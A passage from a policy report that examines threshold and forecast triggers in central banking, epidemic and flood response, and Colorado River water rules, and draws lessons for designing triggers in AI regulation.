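Unemployment fell quickly. City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* had estimated that reaching 7% would take about 750,000 more jobs. The official rate was 7.1% by January 2014 and 6.9% by April, more than two years ahead of that timetable. The Bank replaced the threshold in February, just before unemployment reached it, with guidance based on many measures of spare capacity. It did not raise its rate above 0.5% until August 2018, when unemployment was about 4%.

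The Bank had misjudged both when unemployment would fall to 7% and what that level would mean for inflation. In 2013 its staff estimated that unemployment could settle at around 6.5% in the medium term without pushing up inflation, and the Monetary Policy Committee set the threshold a little above that. The estimate proved much too high. The mistake did not force the Bank to raise rates, because 7% was only the point at which it would reconsider them. But the Bank lost some credibility as a result, and in 2014 a member of Parliament compared it to an unreliable boyfriend.

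### The European Central Bank in 2021

The European Central Bank (ECB) gave forecasts a much larger role. In July 2021 its Governing Council said it would not raise rates until three conditions held together. Lagarde and de Guindos (2021), in *Monetary Policy Statement*, explained them to reporters:

- forecasts showed inflation reaching 2% "well ahead" of the end of the ECB's projection period, which Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, described as roughly the midpoint;
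- forecasts showed inflation staying at 2% or above for the rest of the period;
- the Council judged that underlying inflation, which leaves out the most erratic prices, had already risen enough to be consistent with 2% in the medium term.

The projection period was about three years. The forecasts came from ECB and national central bank staff, but Lagarde stressed that the Council would add its own judgment and not apply the conditions mechanically. The ECB wanted to avoid raising rates too early, as it had done in 2011, when it raised them twice and had to reverse both increases within months. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that on the Council, the heads of the German and Belgian central banks opposed the wording because they thought it committed the ECB to low rates for too long.

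Inflation then rose far above anything in the forecasts. The table shows the ECB's published projections of average inflation for each year, in percent.

| Date of projection | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 1.5 | 1.4 | – |
| September 2021 | 1.7 | 1.5 | – |
| December 2021 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| March 2022 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| June 2022 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| September 2022 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
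| Actual inflation | 8.4 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The December 2021 inflation projection was too low by 5.2 percentage points for 2022 and by 3.6 points for 2023. It also did not meet the forecast conditions, because it showed inflation falling back to 1.8%. In March 2022, when actual inflation was almost 6%, projected inflation was 2.1% for 2023 and 1.9% for 2024. Read literally, that projection missed the second condition by a tenth of a point.

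In June 2022 the Council decided that all three conditions held and announced a rise of a quarter of a percentage point for July. In July it instead raised rates by half a point, the first increase in eleven years, and said it would now decide meeting by meeting. GlobalCapital's *ECB's 50bp rise is all the forward guidance we need* (2022) said that the bank might not have stuck to its plan.

### Whether the rule delayed the first rise

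There is good evidence that the Council felt bound. In early 2022, with inflation at a record, Lagarde said that any decision on rates would have to respect the three conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Despite record inflation, Monetary Institute maintains status quo*. The ECB had also promised to stop buying bonds before it raised rates, and in December 2021 it still planned to be buying them in October 2022. Central Banking's *Lagarde ‘regrets’ forward guidance and Warsh plans ‘family fight’* reports that Lagarde said at a conference in July 2026 that she regretted forward guidance. A wire headline in Metals Mine's *Lagarde* (2026) gives her words as "I was bound by forward guidance in the past".

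Some economists think the information available at the time justified acting. Bruegel's *Tackling inflation* argues that mistakes at the December 2021 meeting delayed the first rate rise. The Council knew by then that inflation had reached 4.9%, or 2.6% on the narrower underlying measure, and its staff expected the economy to grow by 4.2% in 2022. Wieland and Hegemann's *ECB policy and strategy review* finds that simple policy rules, which set interest rates by formula from figures such as inflation and growth, would have called for an earlier response.

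The best defence of the guidance is that a bank without it would have relied on the same wrong forecasts. Bruegel accepts that no forecaster predicted a strong and lasting rise in inflation in late 2021, and thinks it unfair to blame the ECB for not raising rates that year. Other central banks were slow too. The Bank of England made similar forecast errors but had no numerical condition in force, and it started raising rates seven months before the ECB. Britain also had a different labour market, however, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the guidance.

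The projections give a rough idea of how long the rule could have delayed action. In December 2021 they showed inflation below target in both 2023 and 2024, so the Council might well have waited even without the rule. By March 2022 the case for waiting depended on a forecast for 2024 that was a tenth of a point below target. If the Council would otherwise have acted then, the rule delayed it by about four months. The forecast errors probably did more harm than the rule, although the rule made it harder for the Council to ignore forecasts that had already been badly wrong.

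A trigger based on measured inflation would have fired in July 2021, when inflation passed 2%, but also in 2011, when raising rates proved to be a mistake. The ECB designed its conditions to avoid repeating that mistake, and they contributed to its raising rates too late after inflation rose in 2021.

### When every forecaster makes the same mistake

After the surge in inflation, the Bank of England asked Bernanke to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), compared the Bank's record with those of other central banks and private forecasters. The figures below are root mean square errors, in percentage points, for forecasts of inflation one year ahead. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives extra weight to large misses.

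| Period | Bank of England | ECB | Average of private UK forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| January 2020 to March 2021 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| April 2021 to September 2023 | 4.60 | 4.99 | 4.67 |

*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) likewise finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks. This is reassuring about the Bank's competence but discouraging for a forecast trigger, because errors grew sevenfold without warning after five calm years. A regulator who had checked the forecasters' record in 2019 would have trusted them.

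Combining more forecasts would hardly have helped. Bernanke found a correlation of 0.97 between the Bank's errors and those of the private forecasters, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. Suppose many forecasters each have a typical error of 4.6 points, and every pair of them has errors correlated to this degree. Averaging an unlimited number of their forecasts would reduce the typical error only to:

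4.6 × √0.97 = 4.5 points

Panels and markets improve on individual forecasts because separate mistakes tend to cancel out. But people who forecast AI by reading the same papers and relying on the same trends may share their largest mistakes, and evaluator models trained on similar text seem even more likely to share theirs.

Bernanke also found that the Bank tended to start from its previous forecast and adjust it slightly, which could hide a deeper change in the economy. The ECB similarly revised its projections for 2023 upward five times in a row. If forecasters use their information well, each revision should be about as likely to go down as up, so five upward revisions in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains some of the ECB's revisions, but a regulator could still treat a run like this as a reason to examine the forecast more closely before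 it reaches a threshold.

The Bank's convention was to make its forecasts conditional on the government doing only what it had announced. In February 2021 it therefore assumed that the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people whose work had stopped in the pandemic, would end on schedule, although a renewal was widely expected. The government renewed the scheme shortly afterwards, and unemployment was lower than the Bank had forecast. A forecast for an AI trigger should assume only that the duty in question does not take effect, and forecasters should predict everything else, including other safety measures.

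Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England put less emphasis on its central forecast and publish alternative scenarios beside it, partly because a single forecast can't show which policy would work best. The Bank promised to act on all 12 of his recommendations.

### A buffer that officials set

Forward guidance constrained only the central banks that issued it. The countercyclical capital buffer is a closer parallel to an AI duty because it binds private firms. When lending grows dangerously fast, regulators can require commercial banks to fund more of their assets with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses if borrowers default. A bank that falls short faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses.

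International standards agreed after the 2008 crisis provide a formula as a guide. It starts from the "credit gap", the amount by which private debt, as a percentage of GDP, exceeds its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero for a gap of 2 points or less and rises steadily to 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, for a gap of 10 points or more. A gap of 6 points gives:

2.5% × (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 1.25%

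Regulators have to consider this figure but decide the buffer themselves. In Britain, the Bank of England's financial stability committee sets it. The lending boom before 2008 had pushed the trend so high that the gap was negative for years afterwards, and the formula kept giving a buffer of zero. The committee still raised the buffer to 1% in 2018, then cut it to zero in March 2020, as the pandemic arrived, so that banks could keep lending. Banks usually get up to a year's notice of an increase, but a cut can apply at once.

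Financial regulators had decades of data on lending and banking crises and still did not make the formula binding. The British case suggests that they were right, since a strict rule would have left no buffer to release in 2020. But officials with discretion may hesitate to restrain a popular boom. If the formula's result is published, they at least have to explain any departure from it.

### What an AI rule could copy

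The central banks could abandon their conditions at any meeting. The Fed's lasted 15 months, the Bank of England's six and the ECB's twelve. A statute that binds AI developers would be much harder to change. That is part of its appeal after Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause, but it also means a badly chosen threshold would last longer. A legislature could copy the central banks more closely by having the forecast bind the regulator instead of developers. For example, if the forecast risk passed 5%, the regulator would have to inspect the labs and publish a decision within 30 days, so a false alarm would lead to an inspection instead of a pause.

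This gives up the automatic start that makes a forecast trigger attractive, since a regulator under pressure could inspect the labs and then do nothing. The Bank of England said there was no presumption that it would raise rates when unemployment reached 7%. An AI law could include such a presumption, with the duty starting after 30 days unless the regulator publishes reasons for stopping it. Officials could still correct an obvious error, but would find it harder to delay.

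Copying the banks' use of their own forecasts would be riskier. Using their own forecasts spared the banks the worst of the circularity that Bernanke and Woodford had warned of, because a bank knows its own plans and doesn't have to infer the state of the economy from forecasts that depend on other people's guesses about those plans. The practice was also fairly harmless while the banks were constraining only themselves. An AI regulator that made its own forecast could adjust it to impose or avoid a duty on others, so the threshold would hardly restrain the regulator. The Bank of England's third knockout is a better model, because a separate committee made the judgment. A separate committee helps protect against a regulator shading its forecast, but not against an error that all forecasters share.

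The most useful feature for AI regulation to copy is a trigger that does not depend on the forecast. The Fed and the Bank of England promised low rates only while several conditions all held, so the failure of any one could end the promise. The ECB required all its conditions to hold before it would raise rates, so one bad forecast could delay the increase. An AI rule could impose a duty when a forecast exceeds the threshold, but also after a failed capability test or a serious incident, even if the forecast is low. More triggers mean more false alarms, so this design suits reporting and audits better than a pause. For a pause, the same evidence could require the regulator to decide within days whether to keep giving the forecast any weight.

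## Triggers in epidemic and disaster response

Infections in an epidemic can double in a week, so some governments and aid agencies have written rules that start restrictions or release money as soon as a measurement or forecast crosses a threshold. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses expert judgment instead.

### Germany's emergency brake

In early 2021 each of Germany's 16 states had its own COVID-19 restrictions. That April the federal parliament passed a uniform rule, the *Bundesnotbremse* or "federal emergency brake". It used each district's seven-day incidence, the number of infections reported in the past week per 100,000 residents. If the incidence stayed above 100 for three days in a row, restrictions began in that district two days later. A household could then meet only one outsider at a time, most leisure venues closed and residents had to stay at home at night. The restrictions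 ended after five working days in a row below 100. No official had to approve the start or end of the restrictions, and the Federal Constitutional Court later upheld the main ones.

*Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´* (Schuppert, Polotzek et al., 2021) compares the growth of reported infections before and after the law took effect on 24 April. Infections grew exponentially in March and slowed around Easter. After 24 April they fell steeply, at similar rates in all the states. There was no significant change in Hamburg, which had imposed a curfew and strict contact limits three weeks earlier. This pattern is consistent with the restrictions having worked.

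The brake's share of the fall is harder to determine, because the slowdown began about three weeks before the law and vaccination was speeding up. Schuppert and colleagues argue that infections also fell among people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had been vaccinated, and that the weather was too cold for seasonal change to explain the drop. Comparing districts just above the threshold of 100 with those just below it would be a stronger test than comparing the whole country before and after the law.

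The indicator was also unreliable. Testing and reporting broke down so badly over Easter that Schuppert and colleagues had to average across the holiday, which isn't possible under a law tied to the daily figure. A district of 200,000 people reaches an incidence of 100 with 200 reported infections in a week. If it has 210 but its laboratories report 15 of them late, the published incidence is 97.5 and the threshold isn't reached. The figure also depends on how many people take tests, and *The research on the dynamics of the Corona pandemic in Germany* notes that both the reported numbers and the thresholds were disputed. A count of AI incidents would have the same weakness, because it would depend on how hard companies looked for them.

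### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2016 the World Bank announced an insurance scheme against epidemics for the world's poorest countries. *Health as a “global public good”* describes the scheme's aim of drawing private money into outbreak response. The following year the Bank sold $320 million of bonds that paid investors high interest. If an outbreak met written conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to fighting the disease. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, and at least 20 deaths in a second country. For a coronavirus, the outbreak also had to have lasted 12 weeks and still be growing.

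The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but almost all of them died in one country, so the bonds paid nothing, though a separate cash fund in the same scheme did contribute. The bonds' conditions were met only in spring 2020, for COVID-19, and the scheme released about $196 million in April, 11 weeks after WHO declared an emergency. *The devil's in the detail* reports that critics considered the payment late and insufficient, and that Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the scheme "an embarrassing mistake". According to *Consider inequality*, only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions.

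Investors wanted conditions that they could verify and that would rarely be met. Confirmed deaths suited them, but deaths come late in an outbreak. Requiring several conditions also makes a trigger much more likely to miss a serious outbreak. If such an outbreak has an 80% chance of meeting each of four independent conditions, it has only a 41% chance of meeting all four. An AI law triggered only by confirmed deaths in an AI-assisted attack would also rely on a condition that is easy to verify but met late.

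### Austin's calculated thresholds

In Austin, Texas, a task force of scientists, hospital managers and officials calculated thresholds from a goal, whereas Germany's threshold of 100 and the bonds' threshold of 250 were round numbers. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the Austin system, which began in May 2020 and covered about 2.2 million people. It had four stages, from blue (masks and distancing recommended) through yellow and orange to red (stay at home).

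The goal was to keep the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care within the area's 331 available beds, with at least 95% probability and the least social and economic harm. The team scored the harm of a day in the blue stage as 1 and multiplied the score by ten for each stricter stage, so a day in red scored 1,000. It then ran 300 random simulations of the epidemic and looked for the set of thresholds with the lowest score that stayed within capacity in at least 95% of them.

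The indicator was the seven-day average of new daily COVID-19 hospital admissions. Case counts depended too much on testing, and deaths came weeks too late. In the version calculated in October 2020, the yellow stage began above 10 admissions a day, orange above 20 and red above 120. Demand for intensive care might explain the red threshold. If a quarter of the people admitted needed intensive care for ten days each, a steady 120 admissions a day would fill 300 intensive care beds. Each stage had to last at least two weeks, to prevent rapid switching between stages.

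Yang and colleagues compared these thresholds with other rules in a fresh set of 300 simulations:

| Rule | Indicator | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | Hospital admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Austin, yellow and red only | Hospital admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| Based on France's system | Share of intensive-care beds in use for COVID-19 | 39 | 38% |
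| Based on Harvard's criteria | Reported cases | 42 | 0% |

The French thresholds did worse than Austin's on both measures. Intensive-care beds fill up after admissions rise, so a rule based on bed occupancy takes effect late, and the city then needs a long lockdown and may still run out of beds. The two middle stages cut the time in red from 65 days to 14, which supports graduated duties over a single pause. The comparison with the French and Harvard rules favors Austin's, though, because the team had tuned only Austin's to this model.

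In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200, and the team calculated lower thresholds for orange and red. The city delayed the change until admissions started to rise because it feared undermining public trust. It moved to red on 23 December, and on 12 January the number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200. By late March, Austin's county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. The alert system doesn't account for all of that difference, because Austin is younger and richer than much of the state.

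The stages worked mostly as advice. Moving to red imposed few restrictions automatically, and state orders limited what the city could enforce. When Austin and its county tried to stop late-evening restaurant service over the New Year weekend, the Texas Supreme Court blocked them. Duque and colleagues (2020) also warned, in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, that an outbreak confined to a high-risk group, such as nursing-home residents, could raise hospital admissions enough to trigger an unnecessary lockdown.

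An AI law could copy the method by stating the goal and letting a regulator recalculate the thresholds with a published formula. The regulator should publish each change immediately, which Austin did not do. Modeling the effect of each measure would be harder. Yang and colleagues used more than seven months of local hospital data, covering periods with and without strict rules, to estimate how much each stage slowed the virus. Nobody has comparable data on how much an audit or a pause reduces the risk from AI.

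An unnoticed wrong assumption in a model can keep a trigger from firing. African Risk Capacity, an insurance pool for African governments, pays out when the estimated cost of responding to a disaster passes an agreed threshold, as *Innovative health financing for refugees* explains. In 2016 Malawi declared a drought emergency, but the pool's model estimated too little damage for a payment. The model was based on the assumption that farmers had planted slow-maturing maize, when most had switched to a faster-maturing variety. The pool corrected the model and paid about $8 million, but the money arrived about nine months after the declaration.

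### How accurate COVID-19 forecasts were

No major COVID-19 restriction took effect automatically because of a forecast, but forecasts collected in the United States show how well such a trigger might have worked. From April 2020, teams from universities, companies and government sent weekly predictions to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and combined the predictions into one "ensemble" forecast. Each forecast included ranges, such as a 95% interval that should contain the eventual figure 95% of the time. Evaluators compared the teams' forecasts with a baseline that predicted next week's figure would be the same as last week's, with a margin of error based on past changes.

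Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths did fairly well. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that an ensemble of models had 39% less error than the baseline over 79 weeks, and that its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. The ensemble also beat every individual model. The best of these had 37% less error than the baseline, but nobody could have known beforehand which model that would be. So combining forecasts was worthwhile here, although it had barely helped with inflation after 2021.

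Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one week. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead, errors at that range were around three to four times as large as at one week. Abaluck's longest forecasts would extend a year ahead. The death forecasts also tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling.

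Forecasts of cases would have been more useful for a trigger than forecasts of deaths, since cases rise weeks earlier, but they were much less accurate. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. At state level, only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual figure less than half the time, even one week ahead. This happened again in later waves, and the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

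The case forecasts were least accurate when cases were rising or falling fast, which is when a government most needs to know whether to act. Teams were also most likely to predict a rise during weeks when cases were at their peak, so a restriction triggered by a predicted rise would often have started just before cases fell.

Lopez and colleagues think that death forecasts did better partly because forecasters could look at cases, which give a few weeks' notice of deaths. Nothing gave comparable notice of cases. AI forecasts may differ in the same way. Forecasters can use tests of existing models to predict misuse, but they have less evidence for predicting the next jump in capabilities.

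A forecast that lags behind a fast rise can still give some warning. Suppose cases double every week, from 25 per 100,000 now to 400 in four weeks, and a restriction starts when the four-week forecast reaches 400. A perfect forecast would start it today. If forecasters expect growth of only 40% a week, their forecast is always 1.4⁴, or 3.8, times the current figure:

400 / 3.8 = about 104 cases per 100,000

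Cases reach 104 after a little over two weeks, so the restriction starts nearly two weeks before cases reach 400. But an indicator trigger set at 104 cases would have started it on the same day and left much less to argue about. A forecast is worth adding only if it contains information that the latest measurement doesn't.

The Hub also faced the feedback problem, as Cramer and colleagues note. It asked teams to forecast what would happen, allowing for any change in policy. But most teams made some assumption about policy and behaviour, and only 7 of the 28 death models explicitly assumed that behaviour would change. A law that uses several teams' forecasts has to require every team to answer the same question.

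### Aid money released by a flood forecast

River floods are easier to predict than epidemics because water takes days to travel downstream. Since the mid-2010s, Red Cross and Red Crescent societies have used flood and storm forecasts to release aid before a disaster. A national society writes an early action protocol that specifies a forecast, a threshold, a set of actions and a budget. The international federation approves the protocol in advance and sets the money aside. If the forecast crosses the threshold, the society receives the money without launching an appeal.

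The lead time depends on the action. If volunteers need four days to hand out water-purification tablets, a forecast that is reliable only two days ahead is useless. The society then agrees on how often it is willing to act "in vain", helping people when no flood comes. Erin Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, who developed this method for the Uganda Red Cross, set this limit separately for each action. They allowed for how long the benefits last, because tablets handed out two weeks too early are still useful when the flood arrives, whereas an evacuation that early is not.

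The society can then check past forecasts against past floods. In this invented record, the river flooded 16 times:

| Threshold (forecast chance of a flood) | Alarms | Floods caught | Alarms in vain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 14 | 65% |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 45% |
| 70% | 8 | 6 | 25% |

A society willing to act in vain half the time would choose the 50% threshold and accept missing five of the 16 floods. This method is close to the cost-loss rule, but it also uses a record of how many false and missed alarms each threshold would have produced.

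The United Nations used a similar rule on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in 2020. Agencies would prepare when a global model gave more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. They would act when Bangladesh's forecasting centre predicted, five days ahead, that the river would rise well above its danger level. The forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July, and the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to 23,434 households through their mobile phones.

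Ashley Pople and colleagues later compared households that received the money with similar ones that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood, and three months later they were still eating better. The agencies did not choose recipients at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of these results. The study is still the best evidence in this section that acting on a forecast helps people, though it covers a case where the forecast flood arrived.

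An AI law could copy the two steps. A regulator could hire auditors and agree on access to a lab when a long-range forecast passes a low threshold, and start the audit only when a shorter-range forecast or a test confirms the danger. The tolerance for false alarms is harder to copy, because a lab that pauses for a false alarm loses time and revenue and will resist the next one, while a poor family that receives $53 before a flood that never comes can still use the money.

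### WHO's emergency committees

WHO declares health emergencies based on expert judgment, with no numerical threshold. Under the International Health Regulations, its Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an event is extraordinary, could spread to other countries and may need a coordinated international response. A committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who makes the decision. In 2022, nine committee members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. After a declaration, WHO issues recommendations, which governments can ignore.

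The best-known late emergency declaration was for Ebola in West Africa. *Learning from Ebola Virus* reports that a laboratory in Lyon identified the virus in samples from Guinea in March 2014. WHO declared an emergency about 20 weeks later, on 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. A later assessment, quoted in *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, found a "significant and unjustifiable delay".

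*Learning from Ebola Virus* mentions that Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, had earlier been accused of alarmism. If that made her hesitate, false alarms can affect the people who raise them as well as those who hear them. Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, uses internal documents and interviews to support another explanation. By 2014, WHO's staff had come to see Ebola more as a neglected tropical disease than as a global threat, so their system for ranking outbreaks gave it a low priority. An AI panel could also give a danger too low a priority if its members had already misclassified it.

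WHO moved much faster in May 2026, when a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment appeared in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, before the committee had met, which he later said no previous Director-General had done (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed.

At the time of the declaration, laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Congo and two in Uganda, although there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. The pandemic bonds' conditions would have required 250 deaths. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the evidence was enough because two facts pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and Uganda had reported two confirmed cases in Kampala within 24 hours of each other, in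 travellers with no apparent link. Experts could draw this conclusion from a handful of cases because they knew what such patterns had meant in earlier outbreaks.

The early declaration did not contain the disease. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, and identifies rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. The virus had also been spreading for some time before anyone detected it. A trigger can only start a response, and this one led to recommendations and the release of a few million dollars.

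Since September 2025 the regulations have had a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a contagious disease that needs rapid international action and that has spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and seriously disrupted society or trade, or is "at high risk" of doing so. The phrase "at high risk" makes this partly a forecast, but the regulations don't give a probability. WHO has judged that the 2026 epidemic does not meet the definition. The amendments that added this level became binding on every member state that did not reject them in time. South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, reports that the United States and a few others rejected them, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty, and calls the rejection misguided. If countries won't accept a new alert level that leads only to advice, they are even less likely to accept an international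 trigger that could pause their AI companies.

### What AI risks lack

The flood triggers had the best conditions of these cases. Floods are frequent enough to test a forecast, since 25 measuring stations would record about 100 once-in-five-years floods over 20 years. The forecasts were made only days ahead, and everyone could read the height of the river. COVID-19 forecasts also had short horizons and plenty of data, but they failed during the fastest rises, when human behaviour and new variants changed the pattern.

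Forecasts of an AI-assisted biological attack that kills a million people have none of these advantages. No such attack has ever happened, the forecast would have to look months ahead, and investigators might never agree on how much a model had contributed. A single attack might also give no warning, whereas an epidemic gives some as it grows because today's infections cause next week's.

Some AI harms, such as voice-cloning fraud and cyberattacks that use AI, are more like floods. They happen often, so forecasters could predict next month's losses and learn within weeks how wrong they were. But there is no agreed way to measure those losses. Victims often don't report these crimes, and those who do may not know whether AI was involved. A legislature that wanted a forecast trigger could start by requiring banks and large companies to report losses in a standard form, as Austin started by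 collecting and publishing daily hospital admissions. With those reports, an indicator trigger might work well enough by itself, and forecasters would have to show that they could beat it.

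## Budget, health and water laws that act on official projections

Several laws already impose a binding duty when an official projection crosses a threshold. The United States has used such laws to ration water from a river, cut the federal budget and limit Medicare spending, and the European Union (EU) uses projections to police its members' deficits. The river rule worked largely as written for almost two decades, but the other rules did much worse, for different reasons.

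### How a lake level sets water cuts

Arizona, California and Nevada draw Colorado River water from Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. In a normal year they are allowed a total of 7.5 million acre-feet (an acre-foot would cover an acre one foot deep). The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, publishes a monthly projection of reservoir levels over the next two years.

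Under the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages and Coordinated Operations* (2008), adopted in December 2007, the Secretary of the Interior had to use the August projection of Lake Mead's level on the following 1 January. That figure set the cuts for the whole of the next calendar year:

| Projected level, feet above sea level | Arizona's cut, acre-feet | Nevada's cut | California's cut |
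|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,075 | None | None | None |
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 320,000 | 13,000 | None |
| 1,025 to just under 1,050 | 400,000 | 17,000 | None |
| Below 1,025 | 480,000 | 20,000 | None |

The rule avoids the feedback problem because the projection is for 1 January, the day the cut begins, so the cut can't change the lake level that triggers it. Users can keep the lake above a threshold by leaving water in it, but the rule is meant to encourage that. A forecast of AI harm over the next year would not avoid the problem, because it covers the same months as the duty it would trigger, and the duty could change the amount of harm.

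### The projection's record

The first shortage came in August 2021, when the Bureau of Reclamation projected that Lake Mead would start 2022 at 1,065.85 feet. Together with a drought agreement from 2019, which had added further cuts, the rule cost Arizona 512,000 acre-feet, about 18% of its share. The Bureau of Reclamation declared a shortage at the same level for 2024. Its records of the lake's actual level, in *Lake Mead at Hoover Dam, End of Month Elevation*, show how close the first three shortage projections came:

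| August projection | Projected year-end level | Actual level | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,065.85 feet | 1,066.39 feet | 0.5 feet too low |
| 2022 | 1,040.78 feet | 1,044.82 feet | 4.0 feet too low |
| 2023 | 1,065.27 feet | 1,068.18 feet | 2.9 feet too low |

The bands in the guidelines are 25 feet wide, and each of these projections fell in the same band as the actual level. By August most of the year's snow has melted and run into the reservoirs, so forecasters are mainly adding up planned releases.

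Projections a year further ahead were much worse. The Bureau of Reclamation (2021) expected Lake Mead to end 2022 at 1,050.42 feet, with a range of 1,047.31 to 1,061.28. The lake ended below that range, but officials had meanwhile held back water upstream that would have raised it by almost seven feet, so the weather forecast was better than this miss suggests. The Bureau of Reclamation (2022) then expected the lake to end 2023 at 1,021.39 feet, with a range of 1,010.95 to 1,058.63. After an exceptionally snowy winter, it ended the year at 1,068.18 feet. A rule based on projections 16 months ahead would have imposed the largest cuts for 2024, when the lake's actual level warranted only the smallest.

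Projections for Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, have had a more persistent fault. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Reclamation's 24-Month Study Lake Powell Projections* (Wang, Udall and colleagues, 2022) found that from 2010 to 2021 the August projection tended to put the year-end level too high, by as much as about 10 feet. For the second year of each projection, the Bureau relied on river flows in a 30-year reference period, which it updated once a decade. Until autumn 2021 that period was 1981 to 2010, when the median flow was 9% higher than it has been since the present drought began in 2000. Circle of Blue's *Colorado River Forecasts Not a Crystal Ball* explains that the method treats a repeat of each past year as equally likely, however much the climate has changed. The newer reference period is drier, but forecasts have still been too high. Kuhn and Schmidt (2025), in *Awaiting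 the Colorado River 24-Month Study*, report that in July 2025 Lake Powell was 38 feet below the level in a "most probable" forecast.

This bias could arise without anyone having a motive to produce it. Wang and colleagues found that waiting for the September projection would have cut the largest errors to about five feet but given farmers and cities a month's less notice. Drafters of an AI rule would also have to choose between accuracy and warning time.

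### When officials adjusted the number

In 2022 the Department of the Interior calculated the cuts as if Lake Mead had received 480,000 acre-feet of water that the government had kept in Lake Powell to protect that reservoir. This raised the projection used for the cuts from 1,040.78 feet, the projection of Lake Mead's real level, to 1,047.61 feet.

Both figures fall in the same band of the 2007 guidelines. But under the 2019 agreement California, the river's largest user, also had to give up water if the projection was 1,045 feet or lower, so the adjustment spared it a cut, as CNN (2022) reported. The Bureau argued, reasonably, that Lake Mead's users shouldn't be penalised for water left upstream to help Lake Powell. Still, the same officials applied the rule and changed the input that decided whether California lost water. They did publish both numbers, so others could see the change and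 dispute it.

### What replaces the rule after 2026

The guidelines cover operations only through 2026, and the seven states that share the river have failed to agree on replacements. So in August 2026 the Secretary of the Interior, Doug Burgum, adopted a ten-year framework with detailed rules for only the first two years. Under the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), Arizona, California and Nevada lose a fixed 1.25 million acre-feet in both 2027 and 2028, whatever the projections show. If a monthly projection shows Lake Mead falling below 1,010 feet within a year, the Secretary must consult the states and tribes, but further cuts are not automatic.

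Water releases from Lake Powell still depend on forecasts. The August projection of the lake's level on 1 October determines the range of releases for the next year, and officials adjust the releases monthly until April to keep the lake above 3,510 feet. According to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026), Lake Powell and Lake Mead had just reached record lows.

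The forecasts are not to blame for most of this. In the Water Education Foundation's *Milestone Colorado River Management Plan Mostly Worked Amid Epic Drought, Review Finds*, the executive director of the Colorado River Board of California called the guidelines "generally successful" because they had kept the two reservoirs about half full since 2007. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) acknowledges that the measures of the past two decades were not robust enough to stop the decline. The largest cut in the 2007 guidelines was 500,000 acre-feet, less than half of the new fixed cut. The trigger took effect at roughly the right times, but the cuts it required were too small. Now that a shortage is certain, a fixed cut also makes more sense than a trigger.

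### Automatic budget cuts in the 1980s

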